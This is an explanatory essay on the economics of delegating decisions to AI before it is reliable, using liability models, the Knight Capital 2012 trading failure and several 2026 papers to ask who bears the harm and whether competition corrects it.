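# Who pays when AI is given decisions too early, and when competition corrects it

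## What is premature delegation to AI, and how could competition correct it?

A firm delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system's decision take effect without a person approving it first. Examples include a trading program that places its own orders, a claims system that refuses an insurance payment, and a software agent that alters a live database. If an employee can reject the system's recommendation, the system is only giving advice. The difference can be small in practice, since an employee may approve everything within seconds, but that employee can still stop a bad decision before it takes effect.

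*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws finer distinctions, separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Delegation begins when no person stands between the decision and its execution. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the word to mean a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well. The first meaning is more useful for an economic question, because a firm can hand over the power to decide while nobody in particular ends up responsible for the result, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues also point out.

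Firms delegate decisions to AI because it can make them faster and more cheaply than staff can, but this gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, that this is why failures of AI agents can do more damage than failures of systems that only produce text for a person to read. They also judged, in February 2026, that no combination of methods yet secured the reliability that critical fields require.

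Delegating a decision to AI is premature if, at the time, the expected harm to everyone affected exceeds their expected gain. Expected harms and gains are weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected harm of $100,000. Because AI systems change, a decision that a firm should not delegate this year may be safe to delegate in three years.

The delegator is the firm or public body that gives the decision to the AI system. Harm is internalized if the delegator pays for it, and externalized if it falls on anyone else without compensation from the delegator. The internalized share is the fraction of total expected harm that the delegator pays for, from 0 to 1.

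One hopeful view is that competition will end or reduce premature delegation without a regulator, because firms that trust a bad system lose money, customers or credit, and more careful firms take their place. This process can be called market self-correction. Whether it works depends a good deal on who bears the loss.

### Five groups that can bear the harm

The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted the victims of industrial accidents into four classes in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, shipping and other dangerous technologies. First-party victims operate the system. Second-party victims are other staff and users, such as passengers on a ship. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. Perrow noticed that the number of people grows steeply from the first class to the fourth, while their compensation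 for the risk and knowledge of it decline.

Perrow was concerned with deaths. Many delegated business decisions do their damage in money, so the list needs some adjustment.

The owners of a firm that delegates to AI are in the same position as the operators. A wrong trade or a ruined database lowers the value of their firm, often before it affects anyone else.

Counterparties are people who choose to deal with the delegator and can stop. They include customers, lenders, employees and prospective investors. Perrow's passengers are the nearest equivalent.

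Third parties have no dealings with the delegator. When gas escaped from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal in December 1984 and killed thousands, people became victims just by living nearby. An AI system can harm strangers in less physical ways. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of when firms should deploy capable AI, describes how an attacker who takes over an agent with authority over several computer systems can spread damage to critical infrastructure as well as to the firm's customers and partners.

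AI delegation can also harm a whole market, which Perrow's classes don't cover. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Each firm that automates cuts its own costs but also reduces the revenue all the firms depend on, so automation that is profitable for each firm individually can leave all of them worse off. In the paper's model, this harm occurs only when firms compete, not under monopoly. Harm can also spread through shared technology, because a fault in one widely used AI model can appear in every application built on it.

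The last and largest group harmed is society, including later generations. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models a slow form of this harm, in which people who let AI do their thinking get less practice, and the population becomes worse at checking what AI systems produce and at training the next generation. Individual users have little reason to consider this harm, because each contributes so little to it.

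One event may harm several groups at once, and some harm hardly looks like an event. A 1985 review of Perrow's book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* criticized him for neglecting damage that builds up in tiny steps, such as ordinary pollution. A system that wrongly withholds small sums from thousands of people causes this kind of damage, and people may never report it as an accident.

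### The basic test

Let b be the delegator's gain from delegating for a year, p the probability that the system fails seriously in that year, H the total harm if it does, and s the internalized share. The delegator compares its gain with the part of the expected harm that it will have to pay, and delegates if

b > s × p × H.

Society has to count all of the harm, whoever bears it. It is better off with delegation only if

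b > p × H.

Delegation is profitable for the firm but still premature when b is larger than s × p × H and smaller than p × H.

Suppose that b is $10 million a year, p is 5% and H is $400 million. Expected harm is then $20 million a year, twice the gain. A firm that bears all the harm expects to lose $10 million a year, so it does better to wait. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm expects to pay $5 million and come out $5 million ahead, so it delegates, and everyone else expects to lose $15 million. The firm delegates whenever its share of the harm is less than b / (p × H), which here is one half.

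In the same example, a firm that bears a low share of the harm delegates too early. Society should wait until p falls below 2.5%, because 2.5% of $400 million equals the $10 million gain. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm is willing to start once p falls below 10%. If p halved every year, that firm would start two years too soon.

The test is a simple variant of a standard model in law and economics. In Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a potential injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. An injurer who must pay for every accident minimizes the same sum, and so chooses that level. If injurers never have to pay for accidents, they consider only x and spend nothing. Shavell illustrates this with an accident that causes a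 loss of 100. The last column below adds a case he does not compute, in which the injurer pays for half the harm.

| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to an injurer who pays half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society, with a total cost of 13. But in this example, an injurer who pays for half the harm minimizes its own costs by taking no care at all. If the injurer pays a share s of the harm, no care costs it 15s and moderate care costs it 3 + 10s, so moderate care is cheaper only when s is above 0.6. For a firm that delegates to an AI system, care might mean longer testing or narrower permissions, and the firm may choose neither even if it bears some of the harm.

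*The Security Cost of Intelligence* reaches the same result in a different way. Its social planner solves the firm's problem with the breach term multiplied by 1 + e, where e represents the losses that fall on outsiders. In the notation above, s equals 1/(1 + e).

The test leaves out several things. It assumes, as Shavell mostly does, that a firm treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 like a certain bill of $10,000, but a firm afraid of ruin would be more cautious. It also treats the firm's gain as society's gain. This makes b too low if customers gain too, and too high if the firm is only taking sales from rivals. The share s may fall as H grows, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. H is also a sum of money, which is an awkward measure of harm that cannot be undone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the release of private information as an example of harm that is in some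 sense irreversible.

Even so, the test separates two situations that look alike from outside. In the first, a firm bears all the harm but believes that p is 1% when it is really 5%. It expects harm of $4 million, delegates for a gain of $10 million, and is wrong by its own standards. It lacks what Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibration, a match between the trust placed in a system and what the system can do, and experience may supply it. In the second, a firm bears a quarter of the harm and knows that p is 5%. Delegating is not a mistake from its own point of view, so better information would not change its decision.

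### How a market could correct the mistake

The simplest correction happens inside the firm. The system fails, the firm pays, and its managers take the decision back or restrict what the system may do. This requires the loss to fall on the firm and to come soon enough for managers to notice. They learn much more from a system that loses a little money every day than from one whose failures are rare and large. In the example, a firm with a 5% yearly risk has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. By then it has earned $100 million from a decision that was bad from the start, and its managers will probably consider the matter settled.

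Managers must also be able to trace the loss to the delegated decision. Bengio and colleagues note that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that responsibility for an AI system is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable record that runs from the source data through the decision and the action to its effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. A firm without this kind of record may not be able to tell why it had a bad quarter.

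In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system. Delegating saves the worker effort worth c, but the organization bears the errors. If the worker passes on the output unchecked, the expected value to the organization is 1 − 1/R, where R measures the reliability users experience in practice, so the organization wants delegation only when R is at least 1. The worker is willing to delegate once R reaches 1/(1 + c). If c is 0.25, the worker starts delegating at R = 0.8, and the organization loses on average on each delegated task until R reaches 1.

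Something similar can happen with a firm's managers. In the speech *Market discipline and financial stability*, Crockett (2001), then head of the Bank for International Settlements, complained of bonuses that depend on volume or on profits not adjusted for risk. A manager paid this way collects the yearly gain from delegation and may have left before the failure, so the manager's internalized share can be close to 0 even when the firm's is 1.

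If managers do not learn, the firm may fail when the loss is larger than it can absorb, as it was for the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Failure removes the bad decision even if no one has understood it. Malcolm Knight (2003) argued in *Three observations on market discipline* that the prospect of failure can deter firms from taking excessive risks. But failure comes only after the harm, and it limits what the firm will pay, since owners can lose no more than their stake, however large the damage to others.

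Lenders and investors could act earlier, by charging more for capital or refusing it. Crockett said that to do this they need enough information, the ability to interpret it, the right incentives and a way to apply pressure. He doubted that markets reliably supply all four. Those who produce information pay for it while everyone benefits, so there tends to be too little of it, and funding costs may not rise early enough to stop a danger from growing. He was speaking about banks, whose creditors have long experience of judging risk. A lender trying to find out which decisions a firm has handed to software, and how often the software fails, is likely to be in a weaker position.

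Even a perfectly informed lender cares only about repayment. When lending to the firm that bears a quarter of the harm, it would allow for expected losses of $5 million a year. It would not raise the interest rate to reflect the $15 million that falls on other people, because that harm does not threaten the loan.

The last mechanism is imitation, in which rivals copy careful firms, but it works only if those firms do visibly better. If 100 firms all delegate on the terms of the example, about five suffer a failure in the first year and 95 report an extra $10 million. If each firm bears all of its harm, the five lose a total of $2 billion, against total gains of $1 billion, so a rival who counts the failures as well as the successes will see that caution is more profitable. Many will look only at the successes. Crockett observed that going against a profitable trend is risky, because the trend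 can last a long time and the doubter loses business in the meantime.

If the delegating firms bear a quarter of the losses, the five failures cost them $500 million, against the same $1 billion benefit. Delegation is now the better strategy for the average firm, and other firms copy it. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure among AI developers, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

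Perrow was pessimistic even about industries where safety and profit go together. He thought airlines had unusually strong reasons to care about safety, since passengers avoid dangerous ones, but he found that competition still pushed them to raise output and treat safety as one more variable cost. His judgment, which was about the airlines of the early 1980s, is a reason to treat a high internalized share as necessary for market self-correction without assuming it is sufficient.

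### Why customers are an intermediate case

Harm to customers starts as externalized harm, because customers bear it unless the firm compensates them. But unlike bystanders, customers can withdraw their business, so Shavell analyzes firms that harm customers separately from firms that harm strangers.

Suppose that $100 million of the $400 million loss in the example falls on the firm and $300 million on its customers. If the customers stay, the firm's expected cost from failure is $5 million a year, and it goes on delegating. If a failure also drives away business that would have brought the firm $150 million in profit, the cost of a failure to the firm rises to $250 million and the expected cost to $12.5 million a year, which is more than the firm gains by delegating. The departures affect the firm's calculation in the same way as a higher internalized share, but they don't help customers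 who have already lost money. In this example, the firm stops delegating only if it expects a failure to lose it more than $100 million in profit from departing customers.

Customers can only react to harm they see. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that cited a bereavement discount that did not exist, an error a passenger will usually discover when claiming the discount. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a system may learn nothing beyond the refusal. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* includes in the hidden costs of AI the time and money that people spend detecting, appealing and correcting discriminatory decisions, and that users spend checking outputs before relying on them. People who lack the time or money to do this are unlikely to find out what happened.

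Competition can correct premature delegation only if customers have a better alternative and their departure costs the firm money. A long contract may prevent them from leaving, or the alternative may be a firm that uses the same model in the same way. A rejected loan applicant brings in no revenue for the lender to lose. An insurer that wrongly refuses an expensive claim may save money if the customer leaves, unless other customers hear of the case and leave too.

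## What did Knight Capital's collapse in 2012 cost, and who paid?

Knight Capital, a stockbroker in Jersey City, is a useful test of whether markets correct themselves, because its owners bore most of the harm from its mistake. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its automated systems spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It avoided bankruptcy, but a year later it was no longer an independent company.

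The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

The system, an order router called SMARS, took in a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges and other venues until the parent order was filled. No person approved the child orders, so Knight had delegated these decisions to software, though it was conventional software and not AI.

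The fault began with Power Peg, an old function in the router that relied on a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

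In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that was due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

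When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back.

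Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that identified the router and warned of an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop the orders. The technology team then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. According to the SEC, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

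Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and it had no automatic stop tied to the firm's capital. It did not review new code a second time or test old code left on live servers, and it had no instructions for disconnecting a malfunctioning system.

In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the finance professor Varma considers the technician's mistake the least serious of the errors. He thinks the worst were made in 2003 and 2005, before the SEC adopted the rule it accused Knight of breaking. He also thinks it absurd to expect code that only other code can call to repeat checks already made upstream. This objection is less convincing, because an upstream check could not have shown that the router was sending out far more than it had received. But he is right about the dates, and they matter because the broken counter cost Knight nothing for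 seven years, so its managers had no loss to learn from.

### The bill

Knight first put its trading loss at $440 million. Most of the later figures below come from Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012.

| Cost to Knight | Amount |
|---|---|
| Trading loss | $457.6 million |
| Related legal and professional costs | $10.5 million |
| Fees and costs of raising emergency capital | $40.5 million |
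| SEC penalty | $12 million |
| Write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets | $143.0 million |

The first four items total about $521 million. No money left the firm in the write-down, which is an accounting estimate that parts of the business had become less valuable. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight's losses in the market made up nearly all of its punishment.

Knight's market-making division, which traded with customers using the firm's own money, had earned $256.1 million before tax in 2011. The trading loss equaled 21 months of those earnings, and the router had produced only part of them. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event, so the loss does not show that Knight should have kept people in charge of routing orders. In Shavell's terms, Knight spent too little on care, even though it stood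 to bear most of the harm.

### Who paid

Shareholders bore most of the loss. On August 6 a group of investors supplied $400 million in return for preferred shares that they could convert into 73% of the company. The Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch* lists the investors as Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade. The conversion price was $1.50 a share, whereas Knight's shares had not closed below $11.55 in the previous quarter. In February 2013 they stood at $3.74. Over 2012, an investment in Knight lost about 70%, while an index of American brokers gained about 25%.

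Some of what the shareholders lost went to the rescuers. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported a third-quarter loss of $764.3 million, far more than the trading error had cost. Much of the gap was a "deemed dividend" of $373.4 million to the rescuers, which the annual report recorded because they had obtained the right to buy shares for much less than the market price. Knight Capital Group needed money quickly and its shareholders had little choice, since its auditor wrote that the loss raised substantial doubt about whether the company could continue.

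Managers were better protected, at least at first. Chief executive Tom Joyce said the new investors supported him and his team, according to *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Some shareholders sued the company and its directors, claiming that Knight had hidden the risks of its software or failed to guard against them.

The employees' losses are harder to measure. Knight's full-time staff grew from 1,423 at the end of 2011 to 1,524 a year later, mainly because it bought a futures business and expanded in other areas. Spending on pay and benefits fell by 10%, to $525.2 million, but the accounts don't show how much of the fall was due to August 1. Employees who owned shares lost money along with the other shareholders.

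Knight also lost its independence. In December 2012 it agreed to merge with Getco, a high-speed trading company and rival that had helped rescue it, and in July 2013 the two became KCG Holdings. Some shareholders claimed in court that the price was too low and that directors had conflicts of interest, partly because of Getco's role in the rescue.

Knight's customers lost little. Knight said the erroneous orders had not negatively affected clients, as quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). This is plausible for the 212 orders, because Knight kept the surplus shares itself. But Knight had to send customers to its rivals that day, and Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that large brokers could switch more easily than small ones.

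Many customers left quickly. Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, found that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-speed traders, fell by 44% between July and August. That figure covers only one of Knight's services over one month, but the annual report also mentions a drop in orders. Two large brokerages resumed sending orders to Knight on the Monday of the rescue. Knight had removed the faulty software by then, but it can hardly have rebuilt its controls over a weekend, so the brokerages had probably worried more about whether Knight could pay for its trades than about whether its software was safe.

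The third parties were other people trading in the same stocks. In 75 stocks, for example, the SEC says Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

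Themis Trading, a brokerage that often criticized high-speed trading, argued that others besides Knight had paid for the error. It said the error affected anyone who traded one of the stocks during those 45 minutes, and others too, since share prices tend to move together.

### How much of the harm stayed with Knight?

Knight tried to reduce its loss by asking for relief from many of the mistaken trades, but the SEC refused, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported.

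If the exchange had cancelled more trades, it would have reduced Knight's losses at the expense of the people on the other side, some of whom had already acted on the trades. So Knight bore a large share of the cost itself partly because of a fairly new rule about cancellations. Exchanges had tightened their standards after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

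Most of the $460 million went to other traders and investors. When Knight bought at a price that its own orders had pushed up, the seller gained. *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012) describes how other firms' trading systems joined in when prices jumped. Buyers of the unwanted shares probably gained as well. An investor's blog post, Practical Stock Investing's *the Knight Capital Group (KCG) end game*, says that Goldman Sachs apparently bought most of the position when all of Wall Street knew that Knight was in trouble. The post is weak evidence that Goldman was the buyer, but a seller in that situation rarely gets a good price.

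The internalized share depends on whether outsiders' gains count against the harm. If they do, the net harm to society was far below $460 million, and Knight paid more than all of it. If only losses count, the share depends on how much other traders lost. The SEC's order doesn't include a figure, but Knight's share would be below one half only if those losses exceeded $460 million. That seems unlikely, because traders who dealt directly with Knight gained as a group, and trades that didn't involve Knight made up less than half of the volume in the 37 worst-affected stocks.

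Taxes shifted some of the loss to the public. Knight recorded a tax benefit of $189.6 million for 2012, about 35% of its pre-tax loss. At that rate, the government bore about $162 million of the trading loss, if Knight or its successor had enough taxable profit to use the deduction. The deduction probably did little to encourage recklessness, because the government also takes a share of the profits when delegation goes well.

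Knight could bear the trading loss because its shareholders' equity, $1.46 billion at the end of 2011, was about three times as large. But the router had built up positions totaling $6.65 billion. If prices had moved against those positions by an average of 22%, the loss would have consumed all of the equity, and the firm's lenders and trading partners might have had to cover any further loss. Knight would then have borne a smaller share of the loss from the same software fault.

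### Did anyone learn from it?

Knight had already had a chance to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices based on it when the market opened on Monday. Knight bore the loss of nearly $7.5 million itself, noticed it quickly and knew the cause. It restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders, and ten months later one of them did.

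Rivals at least paid attention to the bigger loss. *HFT firms ‘learned a lot’ from Knight Capital loss* reports that the chief risk officer of Tower Research Capital, a high-speed trading firm, told a conference that such firms had "learned a lot" and listed Tower's controls. But a risk officer is unlikely to say otherwise in public, and he could speak with authority only about his own firm.

In August 2013, two other large firms made similar mistakes within a week. On August 16, a faulty system at Everbright Securities flooded the Shanghai market with unintended buy orders. Before disclosing the error, Everbright tried to pass its loss on to people who didn't yet know about it by selling index futures and fund shares. China's securities regulator punished the firm for insider trading.

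On August 20, 2013, a year after Knight's collapse, Goldman Sachs had a trading failure of its own. According to the SEC, Goldman had just introduced software to match its own options orders with those of clients. A configuration error turned provisional orders into live ones at a price of $1, and about 1.5 million options contracts changed hands within minutes of the market opening. Like Knight, Goldman had inadequate controls for stopping orders that would take it past its capital limit.

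The exchanges later cancelled many of Goldman's trades or adjusted their prices under the rules of the options market. Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013) drew attention to the contrast with Knight, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars and its independence because its trades were allowed to stand. Goldman's rivals could therefore draw a different lesson from its error, that a firm may be able to negotiate down its losses from a runaway system.

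In May 2022, almost ten years after Knight's loss, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered a vastly larger order. The bank had some automatic limits but not enough of them. Its controls blocked part of the order, but it still sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Because a person made the original error, the case is a test of safeguards more than of delegating decisions to software.

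Three failures can't show that competitors learned nothing, because errors that better controls prevented don't make the news, and a count of failures means little unless we know how many systems ran safely. A careful firm is also limited in what it can do alone. Fortune (2012) reported the view that testing cannot reveal how one firm's software will interact with thousands of other programs in a live market. That doesn't excuse Knight, because its fault was on a single server and a simple check would have found it.

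Much of what regulators did came before Knight's loss. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits, partly to protect other traders and the financial system. By the time of the loss, Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year and had concluded from its own review that it complied. The case against Knight was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

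Other rules, which competition had not produced, limited the damage on the day. In a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, credited two measures that followed the Flash Crash: automatic trading halts for shares with large price swings, and clear standards for cancelling trades.

In March 2013 the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, a set of requirements for the computer systems of exchanges and other important trading venues. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out that it would have applied only to brokers running large enough trading venues of their own.

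### Why most delegated decisions fail differently

Knight's router had a fault that engineers could find and remove. It made the same error every time someone set the flag, so a test would have exposed the fault. But a system that judges people or prices can be wrong in some cases without having any single fault to find, and each error may look reasonable on its own.

The loss was also unusually easy to see. It began when the market opened, and Knight could put a figure on it by the next day. Investigators later traced it to a missing update on one server. Even Zillow Offers, which bought houses at prices based on an algorithm, had to resell them before it knew how far off its prices had been.

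The cost of a bad decision is even harder to measure when the decision has no market price. When a bank's system rejects someone who would have repaid a loan, the bank's accounts don't show the profit it missed.

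## What do economic models predict when others bear part of the harm?

Knight bore most of the harm from its mistake, so we can learn little from its collapse about what happens when others bear more of it. In an economic model, a modeler can change who bears the harm while keeping everything else the same. Most of the models below predict that a firm that bears only part of the harm will use AI too widely and check it too little. One model of competing firms predicts a better outcome, largely because of what it assumes happens to a firm after an accident.

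### A firm that knows the risk

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* models a single firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attackers. The firm's expected profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The firm's expected profit |
| α | How widely the firm deploys AI |
| d | How much it spends on security |
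| θ | How capable the AI system is |
| μ | How ready the organization is to use AI, for example because it has redesigned its workflows |
| λ | How costly a successful attack is, which depends on how well the firm can contain it |

The first term is the benefit of AI. The second, α²/2, is the cost of reorganizing work around it, which grows faster than deployment. The fraction α / (α + d) is the probability that an attack succeeds. It rises with deployment, because each new agent or connection gives attackers another way in, and it falls with security spending. A successful attack costs the firm λαθ. Capability adds to the damage because the model is about firms that give more capable systems more data and authority than their controls can contain. Capability would not add to the damage at a firm that gave each system only the access it needed.

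For each unit of deployment, the firm does best to spend √(λθ) − 1 on security, which leaves it with an expected loss of √(λθ). Once the firm takes both costs into account, its most profitable level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Now suppose that a regulator can limit deployment but leaves security spending to the firm. The regulator also counts the harm to outsiders, which is e times the firm's own loss. That adds e√(λθ) to the cost of each unit, so the best level for society is

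α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ).

Both formulas apply only when λθ is above 1, because below that point the firm spends nothing on security. The model also requires λ to be below μ + 1, so that some deployment is always profitable for the firm. If the regulator's formula gives a negative number, the best level is zero.

The paper sets θ and μ to 2 and compares several industries. In financial services λ is 1.25, so √(λθ) is about 1.58. The firm chooses a level of 5 − 2 × 1.58 = 1.84. When e is 1, the regulator would choose 5 − 3 × 1.58 = 0.26, about a seventh as much. In retail the two levels are much closer. The last three rows of the table come from putting the firm's choice into the profit function. The paper does not take this step for outsiders.

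| | Financial services | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful attack, λ | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Harm to outsiders as a multiple of the firm's loss, e | 1 | 0.3 |
| Internalized share, 1/(1 + e) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Deployment the firm chooses | 1.84 | 2.62 |
| Deployment the regulator would choose | 0.26 | 2.26 |
| Firm's expected profit at its own choice | 1.69 | 3.42 |
| Outsiders' expected loss at the firm's choice | 2.91 | 0.94 |
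| Net result for society at the firm's choice | −1.22 | 2.49 |

The financial firm's deployment is premature in the sense used here because outsiders lose more than the firm gains, so society would be better off without it. The retailer also goes further than the regulator would like, but society still gains substantially overall. Cutting the retailer back to 2.26 would raise that gain by less than 3%.

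The financial firm knows every number in its profit function, so a bad year would not change its choice.

If the financial firm had to pay for all the harm, it would choose a deployment of 0.53, twice the regulator's level. It would also spend more than twice as much on security per unit of deployment, which makes wider use worthwhile. A regulator that can only limit deployment has to be stricter because the firm keeps underspending on security.

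Better AI can widen the gap between the level the firm chooses and the level the regulator would choose. If AI capability (θ) rises from 2 to 3 in financial services, the firm's chosen level rises from 1.84 to 2.13, while the regulator's falls from 0.26 to 0.19. The firm gets the whole benefit of the extra capability but bears only half of the extra damage.

The paper acknowledges that these numbers are illustrations. It bases λ on IBM's estimates of the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which were $6.08 million in financial services and $3.48 million in retail, and sets the global average of $4.88 million to 1. It gives no comparable source for e, which matters because the gap between the firm and the regulator is exactly e√(λθ). If e were 0.3 in financial services, as it is in retail, the gap there would shrink from 1.58 to 0.47, so the contrast between the two industries comes mostly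 from an assumption about outsiders.

The firm also has no rivals. The paper mentions that competition might push firms to adopt more capable systems even when this lowers the firms' own value, but leaves the question to later work.

### How much checking a firm pays for

A firm also has to decide how carefully to check what its AI does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat this as the central problem of an economy full of AI agents. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They expect the cost of getting work done to fall quickly, while checking still depends on a limited number of experienced people.

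In their theory, a task is expensive to check if experts are expensive or if errors take a long time to appear. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment can look fine for years. Some tasks are therefore cheap to hand to an AI system but too expensive to check, and the theory predicts that firms will often hand them over anyway.

The firm chooses a checking budget, B, to minimize

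C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − v(B)) × L.

Here C(B) is what the firm spends on checking, v(B) is the share of the agents' work that people can reliably check with that budget, and L is the amount of work the agents do. The symbol τ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agents' behavior matches what people want. Catalini and colleagues call ℓ the "priced liability wedge". It measures how much unchecked risk costs the firm through lawsuits, insurance requirements, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation.

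The firm raises its checking budget until another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar in liability. If ℓ is close to zero, checking saves the firm almost nothing, so it sets the budget as low as possible. More deployment raises the budget because more can go wrong, and better-behaved agents lower it.

A simple example, which is not in the paper, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an unchecked system would cause $16 million of harm a year, and a budget of B million dollars leaves 1/(1 + B) of that harm. The firm pays for a share ℓ of the remaining harm.

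| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Checking budget it chooses | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All | $3 million | $4 million |
| A quarter | $1 million | $8 million |
| A sixteenth or less | $0 | $16 million |

The firm's checking budget reaches zero while the firm is still paying for some of the harm. When it pays for a sixteenth of the harm, the first dollar of checking reduces its liability by a dollar and every later dollar reduces it by less, so checking saves the firm no money.

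Even if the law makes a firm liable for all the harm it causes, ℓ can be low when the harm is diffuse, delayed or untraceable, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Suppose that victims can trace half of the harm to the firm, that they claim for half of what they can trace, and that the firm pays them ten years later. If the firm discounts future costs at 7% a year, it treats each dollar of harm as a cost of about 13 cents. In the example, it would spend about $430,000 on checking instead of $3 million.

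Catalini and colleagues give another reason why firms may check AI systems too little. When one firm finds out how a system fails or builds a better tool for checking it, other firms can use what it has learned, so the first firm pays the full cost but gets only some of the benefit. Their formula for this is rough because it assumes infinitely many firms, none of which could affect the total alone. But the old public-goods argument behind it doesn't depend on the formula.

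The theory is less convincing as a description of today's economy. The paper doesn't measure ℓ in any industry or test whether firms with a higher ℓ check more. It describes this part of the argument as a sketch and leaves the full treatment to a later version. One of its examples, Zillow Offers, also doesn't fit, because Zillow took that risk onto its own balance sheet.

The two papers disagree about finance. Catalini and colleagues list financial services among the industries where failure is expensive enough for firms to hire expert checkers. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* assumes that financial firms pay for only half of the harm. Neither paper has data on the share they actually pay.

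### Firms that cannot pay

Full legal liability also fails if the firm doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a firm gains $10 million a year by delegating and runs a 5% yearly risk of doing $400 million of harm.

Suppose the law makes the firm pay for all the harm, but the firm is worth only $100 million. If the system fails, the firm loses that $100 million and its victims are not compensated for the other $300 million. The firm's expected cost is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million a year, so it delegates, just as it would if the law made it pay for only a quarter of the harm.

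Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up risky activities. In this example, any firm worth less than $200 million will delegate, because 5% of its worth is less than the $10 million it gains.

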